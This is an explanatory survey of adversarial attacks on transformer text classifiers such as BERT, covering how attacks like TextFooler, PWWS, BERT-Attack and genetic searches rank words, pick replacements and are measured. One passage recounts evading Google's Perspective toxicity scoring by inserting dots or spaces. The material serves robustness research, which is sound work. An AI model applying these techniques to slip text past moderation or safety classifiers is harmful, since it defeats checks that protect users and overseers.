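# Word-level, character-level and subword-level attacks on transformer text classifiers

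## What is an adversarial text, and how are attacks on text classifiers described?

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam and not spam, positive and negative review, or four news topics. Since Google researchers released the language model BERT in 2018, the most accurate classifiers have mostly been built on transformers, neural networks that interpret each word by relating it to the other words in the text. These classifiers score well on standard tests, but small edits to the wording can make them give a wrong label.

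An adversarial example is an altered text that makes the classifier change its answer although the right answer has not changed. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier built on BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the same classifier rated the line negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. Researchers call the procedure that finds such a text an attack, even when they run it on their own model to see where it fails.

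### From text to label

BERT is first trained as a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then turns it into a classifier by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labelled examples. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter version of BERT on several collections of labelled texts, including 120,000 news items on four topics and 25,000 film reviews marked positive or negative.

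The trained classifier's tokeniser first splits a text into subwords, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Correctly spelt words mostly stay whole, while misspelt ones break up. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), "boston" is a single piece, but "bosfon" becomes "bo", "##sf" and "##on" (the hash marks show that a piece attaches to the one before it). A lookup table replaces each piece with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the version that Jin and colleagues used. Twelve layers revise each vector using information from the others, and the output layer turns the result into one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the label. The softmax function converts the logits z into confidences, which are positive and add up to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j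 exp(z_j).

In an invented example, a classifier gives a film review a logit of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, which softmax turns into 82% and 18%. Someone swaps one word, and the logits move to 1.1 and 0.7, or 60% and 40%. The label is still positive, but anyone who can see the scores knows that the word mattered. A second swap moves the logits to 0.4 and 0.9, or 38% and 62%, and the label changes to negative.

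Other transformer classifiers work similarly. Liu and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, all of which split text into subwords. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) also attacked Llama 2 in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Llama 2 generates text, but it can serve as a classifier when the text to be classified is placed in a suitable instruction.

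BERT also has a second role in this literature. An attacker can use the original masked language model, without fine-tuning, to suggest replacement words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of hiding the last word of "the food was good". The model may well propose "bad", since it predicts words that fit the sentence and "bad" fits perfectly. The classifier under attack is a separate model, and the attacker need not have access to its internals.

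### The formal definition

Write h for the classifier, x for a text and y for its correct label, and suppose that the classifier starts out right, so that h(x) = y. For Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, a second text x′ is an adversarial example if

h(x′) ≠ y and ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ρ measures how perceptible the difference is and ε is a limit fixed in advance. Jin and colleagues put the limit the other way round, as a similarity that must not fall below a threshold: Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε.

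For character edits, the obvious ρ is the edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a classifier k-robust at a text if no other text within distance k changes the label. Checking every text within that distance is impractical for all but the smallest k. By their formula, a text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols has up to 11,228 variants at one edit, and the number grows exponentially with k. Practical attacks therefore try only a small part of the possible edits, and they differ largely in which edits they try.

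The attack also needs some way to tell whether an edit has helped. Guo and colleagues use the margin loss,

max(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k + κ, 0),

which shrinks as the best wrong class catches up with the right one, and reaches zero once the wrong class leads by κ. In the illustrative review above, with κ set to 1, the loss falls from 2.5 to 1.4 and then to 0.5. This is an untargeted attack, for which any wrong label will do. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, distinguish it from a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular wrong label. With only two classes there is no difference.

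The weak point of the definition is ρ, which stands in for the requirement that the right answer stay the same. No formula captures that requirement. Guo and colleagues point out that inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, since a classifier that changes its label after such an edit is correct. A text can thus meet the formal definition without being a real adversarial example, because the edit has changed the right answer.

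Only people can judge whether an altered text is valid and whether it is natural. It is valid if people still give it its original label or meaning, and natural if they take it for ordinary human writing. "The food was bad" is natural, but it is invalid as a rewrite of "the food was good" because it reverses the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "a mood of optimism" to "a mooP of optimism" to fool a character-level network (not a transformer). That change is valid but unnatural, since people can still read the phrase but wouldn't write it that way.

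### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each input vector shifted slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every position in the text.

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target model's outputs. In a score-based attack, each query (one text submitted to the target model) returns the scores for all classes. Jin and colleagues assume this access for their attack, TextFooler, as do Garg and Ramakrishnan, who call it a "soft-label" setting. In a label-only or "hard-label" attack, each query returns only the winning label. In the illustrative review, a label-only attacker would have seen no effect from the first swap, because the label did not change. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares texts against a substitute model and only then submits them to the target,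 hoping that both models share the weakness. Guo and colleagues do this with their own white-box attack, GBDA, by drawing many variants from it and submitting them to a different model, from which they need only labels.

Attackers have had score access to public services as well as to laboratory models. Huq and Pervin recount that in 2017 Hosseini lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective service returned, just by putting dots or spaces inside the offending words.

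Authors use the labels "black-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Bangla sentiment classifiers, calls one of its attacks "gray-box" because it queries the model with each word left out in turn to see which words matter. The paper classes TextFooler as black-box, although TextFooler does the same thing. It is safer to classify attacks by what the attacker receives for each query than to rely on these labels.

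### Units of editing and the usual family names

An attack can edit characters, words or subwords. Character edits look like typos. Word edits look like a different choice of words and carry more risk of changing the meaning. Subword edits replace pieces of text that are units in the model's vocabulary. Replacing a piece that is a whole word produces a new word, while replacing a fragment produces something like a typo. "Token" causes some confusion because it means a word in descriptions of some attacks and a subword in others.

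The table lists ten well-known attacks, first published between 2017 and 2024. BERT-Attack, introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), uses a masked language model against classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. The importance score in the third column, also called saliency, measures how much a word or position matters to the model's current prediction. A candidate is a replacement that the attack considers for a chosen position.

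| Attack | Access | Ranking of positions | Source of candidates | Unit | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Scores | Word saliency | Synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus | Word | Morris and colleagues |
| TextFooler | Scores | Score change when the word is deleted | Nearest words in a synonym-tuned vector space | Word | Jin and colleagues |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | Score drop when a mask hides the word | Masked language model | Word; subwords for rare words | Li and colleagues |
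| BAE | Scores | Score drop when the word is deleted | Masked language model | Word, replaced or inserted | Garg and Ramakrishnan |
| DeepWordBug | Scores | Effect of the word on the scores, from both ends of the text | Simple typos | Character | Huq and Pervin |
| TextBugger | Gradients or scores | Gradients, or the key sentence and then its key word | Typos, look-alike characters, similar words | Character and word | Huq and Pervin |
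| Charmer | Scores | Loss after a test character goes into each position | Every character of the alphabet | Character | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
| HotFlip | Gradients | One gradient rates position and replacement together | Alphabet, or vocabulary under limits | Character; also word | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
| GBDA | Gradients; labels when transferred | None: all positions change together | The model's whole vocabulary | Subword | Guo and colleagues |
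| CWBA | Gradients | Size of the gradient at each word | The model's subwords, with a preference for look-alikes | Subword, seen as typos | Liu and colleagues |

The terms "saliency-based", "BERT-based" and "subword-based", which writers often use to sort these attacks into families, describe three different properties of an attack. "Saliency-based" describes how an attack ranks positions, "BERT-based" where its candidates come from, and "subword-based" which unit it edits. An attack can have more than one of these properties, so it makes little sense to ask whether saliency-based attacks beat BERT-based ones.

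BERT-Attack is the clearest case because it fits all three names. It ranks words by how far the correct label's score drops when each word is masked, takes candidate replacements from BERT, and recombines subwords into a replacement where BERT's tokeniser has split a rare word. CWBA fits two of the names because it ranks words by gradient and edits subwords, but it does not use a masked language model to propose candidates. PWWS fits only the first name, for attacks that rank words. The ranking column is empty for GBDA, so claims about how attacks rank words do not apply to it.

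### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a software toolkit that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, builds every attack from a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method.

The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded and usually also measures how close it is. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, this measure is the score of the correct label, which the attack tries to lower. The transformation generates possible edits without checking their quality, such as thesaurus synonyms, swapped letters or the guesses of a masked language model. Constraints then reject edits that break a rule. Typical rules require the new word to be the same part of speech, cap the share of words changed, protect stop words such as "the", or set a minimum similarity score. The search method decides which edits to try and in what order, querying the classifier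 as it goes. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, adopted the same four parts to classify attacks.

Breaking attacks down this way shows how much they share. Half of the 16 attacks that came with the toolkit use the same search, which ranks the words by importance and then replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important. They include PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE, DeepWordBug and the black-box form of TextBugger. Those six differ mainly in their transformations and constraints, and in some details of how they compute the ranking.

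Attack families are not named after their constraints, and the constraints tend to go unnoticed. BAE and BERT-Attack both use BERT to propose words, but TextAttack's version of BAE rejects any edit that takes the similarity score below about 0.94, while its version of BERT-Attack accepts scores as low as 0.2. The looser limit gives an attack far more texts to choose from, so its success rate will look better even if its candidates are no better.

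### How researchers measure an attack

Two measures of success are in common use, and they differ in the denominator. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly, and that after the attack it still labels 90 correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts still classified correctly, here 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. Attack success rate is the share of texts first classified correctly that the attack turns into errors, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. The 100 texts that the classifier got wrong from the start lower its accuracy but do not count as successes. When both accuracies cover the same texts, one can convert between the two measures:

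success rate = 1 − (after-attack accuracy / original accuracy).

In 2019 Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to reduce a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, which is a success rate of 86.7% by this formula. Ahmed and colleagues still used the same definition in 2025, with TextFooler and BAE as their baselines. BAE reached a success rate of 54.2% in their tests on Bangla classifiers.

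A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack changed the text and how many queries it used. For word attacks, researchers report the share of words changed. For character attacks, they report edit distance, which favors character attacks in any comparison with word attacks because replacing one long word takes many character edits. The similarity score is the cosine similarity of two texts' vectors from a sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The number of queries per text indicates how practical a black-box attack would be against a service that charges for answers or monitors for large numbers of near-identical requests. In the TextFooler test just mentioned, the average text was 43 words long. The attack changed 22% of the words, left a similarity score of 0.57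 and needed 357 queries per text.

None of these numbers establishes validity or naturalness, so the more careful papers also have people judge samples. Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed original and altered reviews and had three annotators label each review's sentiment without knowing which were altered. The annotators then rated from 1 to 5 how grammatical each review was and how likely it was to come from the original collection. Jin and colleagues used two native speakers per task and also asked them whether each altered sentence was similar to its source, dissimilar or ambiguous.

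## How does an attack choose which words to change?

A text of W words, with T possible replacements for each, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to explain why no attack can try every version. A 20-word film review with five synonyms per word has about 3.7 quadrillion. Most attacks therefore narrow the search with importance scores, which they compute in different ways.

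### Four importance scores

The most direct way to find out what a word contributes is to take it out and query the classifier again, which is what TextFooler does. Write F_Y(X) for the classifier's confidence in the correct label Y, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the label survives the deletion, the importance score is simply the fall in confidence:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion flips the label to some other class Ȳ, Jin and colleagues add the confidence that the new label has gained:

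I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)].

The extra term can change the order of the words only when there are more than two classes, because with two classes a deletion that flips the label always lowers the confidence further than one that doesn't. Suppose a classifier labels a news item as business with 60% confidence and gives science 20%. Removing "shares" lowers business to 40% but doesn't change the label, so "shares" scores 0.20. Removing "chip" lowers business only to 42%, but science rises to 50% and becomes the predicted label. "Chip" therefore scores 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48, and TextFooler edits it first. After ranking the words, TextFooler removes stop words from the list, regardless of their scores.

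BERT-Attack keeps the word's place in the sentence and hides the word behind BERT's mask symbol. It also measures the effect on the logit o_Y instead of the confidence:

I(w) = o_Y(S) − o_Y(S with w masked).

Logits help when the classifier is very confident, because they can change a lot while the confidence barely moves. With two classes, if the correct label's logit lead shrinks from 6 to 4, its confidence falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If the lead starts at 1, the same drop of 2 takes the confidence from 73% to 27%. But a single logit can be misleading, because the logits of all classes may fall together and leave the confidences unchanged. Li and colleagues keep only a fixed share of the top-ranked words for editing, which limits the damage to the text.

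Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, put an "unknown" token in the word's place, the stand-in that a classifier with a fixed list of words uses for anything not on the list. They call the resulting fall in probability the word's saliency:

S(x, w_i) = P(y | x) − P(y | x with w_i unknown).

All three methods need one query per word before the attack changes anything. In the 2019 tests of TextFooler on BERT, these queries made up roughly an eighth to a fifth of the total. BERT-Attack uses fewer queries afterwards, so they made up nearly half of its total on IMDB film reviews (215 words and 454 queries on average).

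An attacker with access to the model's internals can skip these queries. CWBA takes the gradient of the margin loss ℓ with respect to each word's vector and uses its length as the score:

I(w) = ‖∇_w ℓ‖₂.

If the tokeniser has split the word, Liu and colleagues average the gradient lengths over its subwords. Gradients describe the effect of only tiny changes to a word's vector, but replacing the word changes the vector a lot. A word with a large gradient may also have no synonym whose vector lies in a direction that harms the classifier's prediction.

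An attacker who receives only labels can compute none of these scores.

### PWWS: weighing the word against its best replacement

A word can matter a lot to the classifier and still be a poor target if none of its candidate replacements lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Ren and colleagues designed PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) to address this problem. It measures how much each word's best replacement would lower that confidence before deciding the order in which to replace words.

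The candidates for an ordinary word are its synonyms in WordNet. For a named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, the attack also adds the most frequent entity of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label. This favours names that the classifier associates with other classes.

PWWS then tries every candidate for every word in the original text. For each word it keeps the candidate w_i* that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and records the size of that fall:

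ΔP_i* = P(y | x) − P(y | x with w_i* in place of w_i).

Finally it multiplies this fall by the word's saliency, after softmax has turned the saliencies into weights:

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i*.

The attack replaces the words in descending order of H, using the substitutes it has already chosen, and stops when the label changes. The table shows an example with three words and invented numbers.

| Word | Saliency | Softmax weight | Fall from best swap | PWWS score |
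|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.311 | 0.30 | 0.093 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.268 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

PWWS starts with the second word because its best synonym lowers the probability of the correct class three times as much as the first word's does, whereas a ranking by saliency alone would start with the first word.

The softmax step limits how much saliency can affect the ranking. Two saliencies within one text can differ by at most 1, so no word can weigh more than e ≈ 2.7 times as much as another. In the table, the first word is ten times as salient as the third but weighs only 1.6 times as much. PWWS therefore ranks words mostly by the effect of their best replacement, and saliency adjusts the ranking only mildly.

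The named-entity swap is harder to justify. One of the paper's examples is a negative review containing the sentence "i gave this movie 1/10!" PWWS changed "1/10" to "7", apparently under this rule, and a convolutional network's prediction went from negative with 83% confidence to positive with 90%. The paper counts this as a success with a single replacement, but the edit also changed the reviewer's rating. The rule also needs a labelled dataset, which many attackers won't have. TextAttack omits the rule from its version of PWWS for that reason, so the toolkit's results are for PWWS without named-entity swaps.

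### How much does the order matter?

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested their ranking on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it edited the most important words first, 20.2% when it edited words in random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important. It changed 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0% of the words, respectively. The ranking therefore helps, but the attack still overturned about two-thirds of the correct predictions when it used the reverse order.

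Choosing words at random weakened CWBA much more. In the 2022 tests on AG News, the four-topic news collection, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 3.2% when CWBA used the gradient to choose words, but only to 54.2% when it chose them at random. The random version also used more than twice as many queries (13.4 against 6.1) and made larger edits. CWBA attacks only 2 to 15 words per text, so it can't make up for poor choices by attacking the remaining words.

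Most word attacks can keep changing words, and for them the order matters less. Yoo and colleagues compared rankings on BERT while holding the candidates and constraints fixed. They used Yelp business reviews, the much shorter film reviews known as MR, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. They tried three sources of candidates on each collection, for a total of nine tests. In eight of them, random order came within five percentage points of TextFooler's deletion ranking, and in one it was slightly ahead. Random order also took less computation because it doesn't require scores.

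A large exception is Yelp with candidates from the HowNet dictionary, where attacks succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with deletion ranking and 72.3% with random order. The similarity limit in that test probably explains the gap. An attack that goes in random order can use up the permitted difference from the original on words that don't matter, leaving too little for the words that do.

The same benchmark gives weaker support for using gradients than CWBA does. With HowNet candidates, gradient ranking reached 77.6% on Yelp, not far above random order. On SNLI it reached 68.4%, well below the 82.6% of random order. CWBA also uses gradients to choose its replacements from the subwords in the model's vocabulary, so a large gradient is a better indication of what CWBA can achieve than of what an attack restricted to dictionary substitutes can.

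Ren and colleagues had already found in 2019 that saliency alone was a poor way to choose which words to change. They attacked six classifiers, all convolutional or recurrent networks rather than transformers, and used the same kind of candidate replacements with every ranking. Changing words in order of saliency worked better than going from left to right on three classifiers, worse on two and equally well on one. PWWS worked better than both on all six. For instance, the accuracy of a recurrent network that sorted Yahoo questions by topic fell from 92.0% to 62.5% under either simpler order and to 53.0% under PWWS.

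### Gaps in the text and interactions between words

Deleting a word, masking it or replacing it with the unknown token produces text unlike the sentences the classifier was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning examples contain no mask symbols, and deleting a verb usually leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Part of any fall in confidence may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the loss of that particular word. These methods also measure only the effect of removing a word, whereas the attack will replace it with another.

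A ranking computed once, on the original text, also does not account for how words interact. In the invented line "a superb, wonderful film", either adjective may be enough for a confident positive label, so deleting one changes little while the other remains. Both get low scores even though the prediction depends on them together. Once the attack replaces one, the other becomes important, but it stays near the bottom of the list. TextFooler and BERT-Attack keep the fixed order but choose each replacement by testing it in the partly altered text, whereas PWWS, as published, chooses both the order and the replacements before its first edit.

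Full greedy search avoids both problems. It tries every candidate at every position, keeps the most damaging swap, and repeats the process on the altered text. Yoo and colleagues included it in their benchmark, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of each problem. Deletion ranking and the benchmark's version of PWWS both fix the order in advance and choose replacements as they go, but only PWWS tests real replacements before fixing the order. Full greedy search also tests real replacements, but it updates the order after every edit.

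On average over the nine BERT tests, PWWS has a success rate 4.7 points higher than deletion ranking, and full greedy search is another 1.6 points higher. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them thus seems to lower the success rate more than computing the order only once. But the results vary a good deal between tests. Nearly half of the gain from PWWS comes from a single test, MR with HowNet candidates, where the success rate rose from 53.6% to 73.6%. On the long Yelp reviews, updating the order raised the success rate by four to five points with two of the candidate sources but lowered it by two points with the third.

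It is harder to tell whether gaps cause trouble because they look odd or because they give no information about the replacement. Deleting a word looks odd in a different way from inserting an unknown token, yet Yoo and colleagues found that rankings based on the two methods performed about equally well. This suggests the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because both kinds of gap could distort the scores in much the same way.

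Updating the order also reduces the number of edits. With candidates from a synonym-tuned vector space, full greedy search changed 3.4% of the words in successful attacks on Yelp reviews, compared with 6.9% for deletion ranking, but it needed 810 queries per successful attack instead of 189.

### Wider searches and what they cost

Greedy search keeps one edited text and never revisits an earlier choice. Beam search keeps the b best texts after each round and extends all of them, so a swap that looks second-best at first can still end up in the final text if it works well with a later one. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search in HotFlip. Full greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

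A genetic algorithm maintains a population of altered texts. In the attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, the population has 60 members, each of which starts as the original text with one word replaced. The algorithm picks that word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and chooses the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most. In every later generation, it keeps the best text unchanged and fills the other places with new texts. To make each new text, it draws two parents at random, favouring better texts, then mixes their words and replaces one more word in the result. It stops when the classifier mislabels a text or after 20 generations.

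Particle swarm optimisation is a search method inspired by flocks of birds. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) adapted it to sentences in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* because they considered the existing greedy and genetic searches inefficient. Each "particle" is one altered version of the text, and its "velocity" is a set of numbers that determine how likely each word is to change. The search keeps track of the best version each particle has reached and the best version found by the whole swarm.

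In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the swarm's. It is more likely to copy from its own in early rounds, which spreads the search out, and from the swarm's in later rounds, which draws the particles together. It may then undergo a random substitution with probability max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words that already differ from the original. This probability is 50% when a quarter of the words have changed and zero when half have. Zang and colleagues used 60 particles and at most 20 rounds, the same limits as the genetic attack.

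The table shows how the methods compared on BERT in 2020, all using WordNet synonyms as candidates. The second column shows how the number of queries grows, where p is the population or swarm size and g is the number of rounds. Yoo and colleagues count queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Queries grow with | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
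| Random order | W·T | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Gradient ranking | W·T | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Deletion ranking | W·T | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| PWWS ranking | W·T | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Full greedy search | W²·T | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b·W²·T | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

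On short film reviews, beam search matches the success rate of the two population methods with a fraction of the queries. On long reviews, the particle swarm has a much higher success rate than the other methods, but it needs about 120 times as many queries as deletion ranking. Across all 15 tests, which also covered a recurrent network, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

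When queries are limited, the ranking methods usually do better than their final success rates suggest. On both review collections, they found many of their adversarial examples within the first few queries, while the population methods were slower. Deletion ranking first uses queries to score every word, but it beat random order at all but the smallest query limits. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for texts longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries is no concern.

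They also suggest that attacking a transformer may be approximately a submodular problem, where each further edit adds less as edits accumulate. "Superb, wonderful" would be a counterexample, since the second edit achieves more than the first. Greedy search is known to come close to the best solution of many submodular problems. On Yelp, however, the particle swarm's success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher with the same synonyms, so at least one review in nine had a successful combination that full greedy search did not find.

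Comparisons between complete attacks are much less informative about search. On IMDB reviews, Li and colleagues reported 454 queries per text for BERT-Attack, 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for Alzantot's genetic attack. The genetic attack took 43 minutes per text and reduced BERT's accuracy to 45.7%, while BERT-Attack took 16 seconds and reduced it to 11.4%. But the genetic attack was tested on only 50 texts, and the three attacks use different candidate words and constraints. When Yoo and colleagues made these the same, the genetic algorithm beat deletion ranking in eight of the nine BERT tests, though on Yelp it used 27 to 35 times as many queries. The genetic attack therefore needs many queries because of its search, but its poor success rate on IMDB probably comes from its candidates and constraints.

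*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) returned to genetic search with GAversary, an attack tested on BERT and two older networks. GAversary picks a word at random, excluding stop words, rather than using importance scores. It then tries several replacements and keeps the one that changes the prediction most. Random selection is meant to avoid local optima, which are texts that no single further edit improves even though a better combination of edits exists.

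On MR reviews, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. BAE cut it to 36.5%, and A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by gradient, cut it to 59.8%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T, and used 133 queries per text, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T. Its lead over BAE was smaller on AG News, where GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2% and BAE cut it to 81.6%.

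These figures can't show that random choice with evolution beats ranking, because GAversary places no limits on part of speech or similarity, whereas Singh and colleagues ran BAE in its strict toolkit version. Yoo and colleagues criticised this kind of comparison in 2020. The GAversary paper is also inconsistent about the amount of searching. Its description gives a population of 60 and a limit of 20 generations, but its list of settings gives a population of 20 and a limit of 30 generations.

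## Where do replacement words come from, and what does BERT add?

Once an attack has chosen a word to change, it needs candidate replacements. PWWS looks them up in the WordNet thesaurus. TextFooler (2019) finds them by comparing word vectors, while BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE (all 2020) get them from a masked language model. Thesauruses and word vectors supply words similar to the original regardless of whether they fit the sentence, whereas a masked language model supplies words that fit the sentence but may mean something quite different. Many steps in these attacks compensate for what their source of candidates leaves out.

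### Word vectors adjusted for synonyms

Word vectors usually come from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Opposites also occur in similar contexts, so a word's nearest neighbours are often poor replacements for it. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) gave these examples in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* and corrected the vectors with 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs.

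Write u and w for the original vectors of two words, u′ and w′ for the adjusted ones, and d for distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. Counter-fitting moves the vectors so as to minimise the sum of three costs:

- for antonyms, Σ max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′));
- for synonyms, Σ d(u′, w′);
- for words that were close neighbours to begin with, Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)).

The antonym penalty is zero once the cosine of the two vectors is zero or less, while the synonym penalty is zero only when the vectors point the same way. The last penalty discourages moving words apart if they were originally neighbours, which preserves most of the information already in the vectors. Counter-fitting can also correct word pairs that are in neither list, which accounted for five of eight misjudged pairs it fixed in one test.

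After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". But the neighbours of "British" still include "London" and "BBC", which are related but not synonyms.

### TextFooler: neighbours and filters

TextFooler takes its candidates from these adjusted vectors. For each word in its ranking, it collects up to 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, so "afford" could not replace "expensive". Then it swaps each remaining candidate into the text and discards it if the similarity score between the texts before and after the swap is too low. It queries the classifier once for each candidate that passes all these filters.

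If any candidate replacements change the label, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. If no candidate lowers the confidence, it leaves the word unchanged.

Suppose a classifier labels "the service was slow" negative with 74% confidence, and "slow" ranks first. The table shows how the filters apply to six candidate replacements, using invented numbers and a similarity threshold of 0.88.

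| Candidate | Cosine with "slow" | Part of speech | Similarity score | Confidence in "negative" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.64 | | | | Too far from "slow" |
| slowly | 0.82 | Adverb | | | Wrong part of speech |
| dim | 0.71 | Adjective | 0.80 | | Changes the sentence too much |
| slower | 0.76 | Adjective | 0.96 | 69% | Label unchanged |
| unhurried | 0.73 | Adjective | 0.91 | 28% | Label changes |
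| sluggish | 0.79 | Adjective | 0.95 | 44% | Label changes; chosen |

"Unhurried" does more damage than "sluggish", but the attack needs only one change of label, so it can afford to choose the closer sentence.

Jin and colleagues chose 50 neighbours and a minimum cosine of 0.7 by trial, because more neighbours or a lower minimum gave more varied candidates but less similar texts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) and *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) both give the minimum cosine as 0.5 instead.

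The similarity check is also weaker than its threshold suggests. Hauser and colleagues point out that it compares each new text with the version just before the swap, not with the original. They tested a version with a cosine threshold of 0.878, or an angle of 28.6 degrees. Two swaps that turn the text's vector in the same direction could therefore move it 57 degrees from the original, a cosine of only 0.54, and still pass. When Hauser and colleagues compared every text with the original instead, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG News fell from 85% to 25%.

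Even in its weak form, the check filters out some bad candidates. Without it, TextFooler replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "mise" instead of "spot". In the 2019 tests, removing the check also made the attack a little stronger. BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, and the attack changed fewer words on both datasets because it could use more damaging replacements.

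### BERT-Attack: one pass over the visible text

BERT-Attack runs the whole text through a masked language model once, with no word hidden. At each position the model gives a probability to every subword in its vocabulary, and the attack keeps the K most probable. Hauser and colleagues tested a version with K = 48.

Li and colleagues leave every word visible when they use BERT to generate replacements, even though BERT was trained to predict masked words. They justify this with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, the remaining words provide very little information, and "dog" is as good a guess as "cat". If "cat" stays visible, BERT uses its vector along with those of the surrounding words to make the prediction at that position, so the candidates tend to stay closer to "cat" in meaning. Leaving the text unmasked also saves time, because masking would require a separate run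 of the model for each word.

The single pass fits all the candidates to the original text, so after several swaps, a candidate for a later word may no longer suit the words around it.

For a word that is a single unit in BERT's vocabulary, BERT-Attack removes stop words from the K predictions. In sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms, which it identifies using resources from Mrkšić and colleagues. It then tries the remaining candidates on the classifier and stops at the first one that changes the label. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's logit most and moves on to the next word. TextFooler instead tests all the candidates left after filtering before choosing one, which takes more queries but can find a closer match.

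Rare words need an extra step, because BERT's tokeniser splits them and the model makes a separate set of predictions for each piece. For a word of t subwords, BERT-Attack forms every combination of the K predictions at each position, which makes K^t combinations. With K = 10 and t = 3, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. BERT-Attack ranks them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sequence, and keeps the 10 with the lowest values. If the model gives the pieces probabilities p_1 to p_t, the perplexity is

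exp(−(1/t) Σ_i ln p_i).

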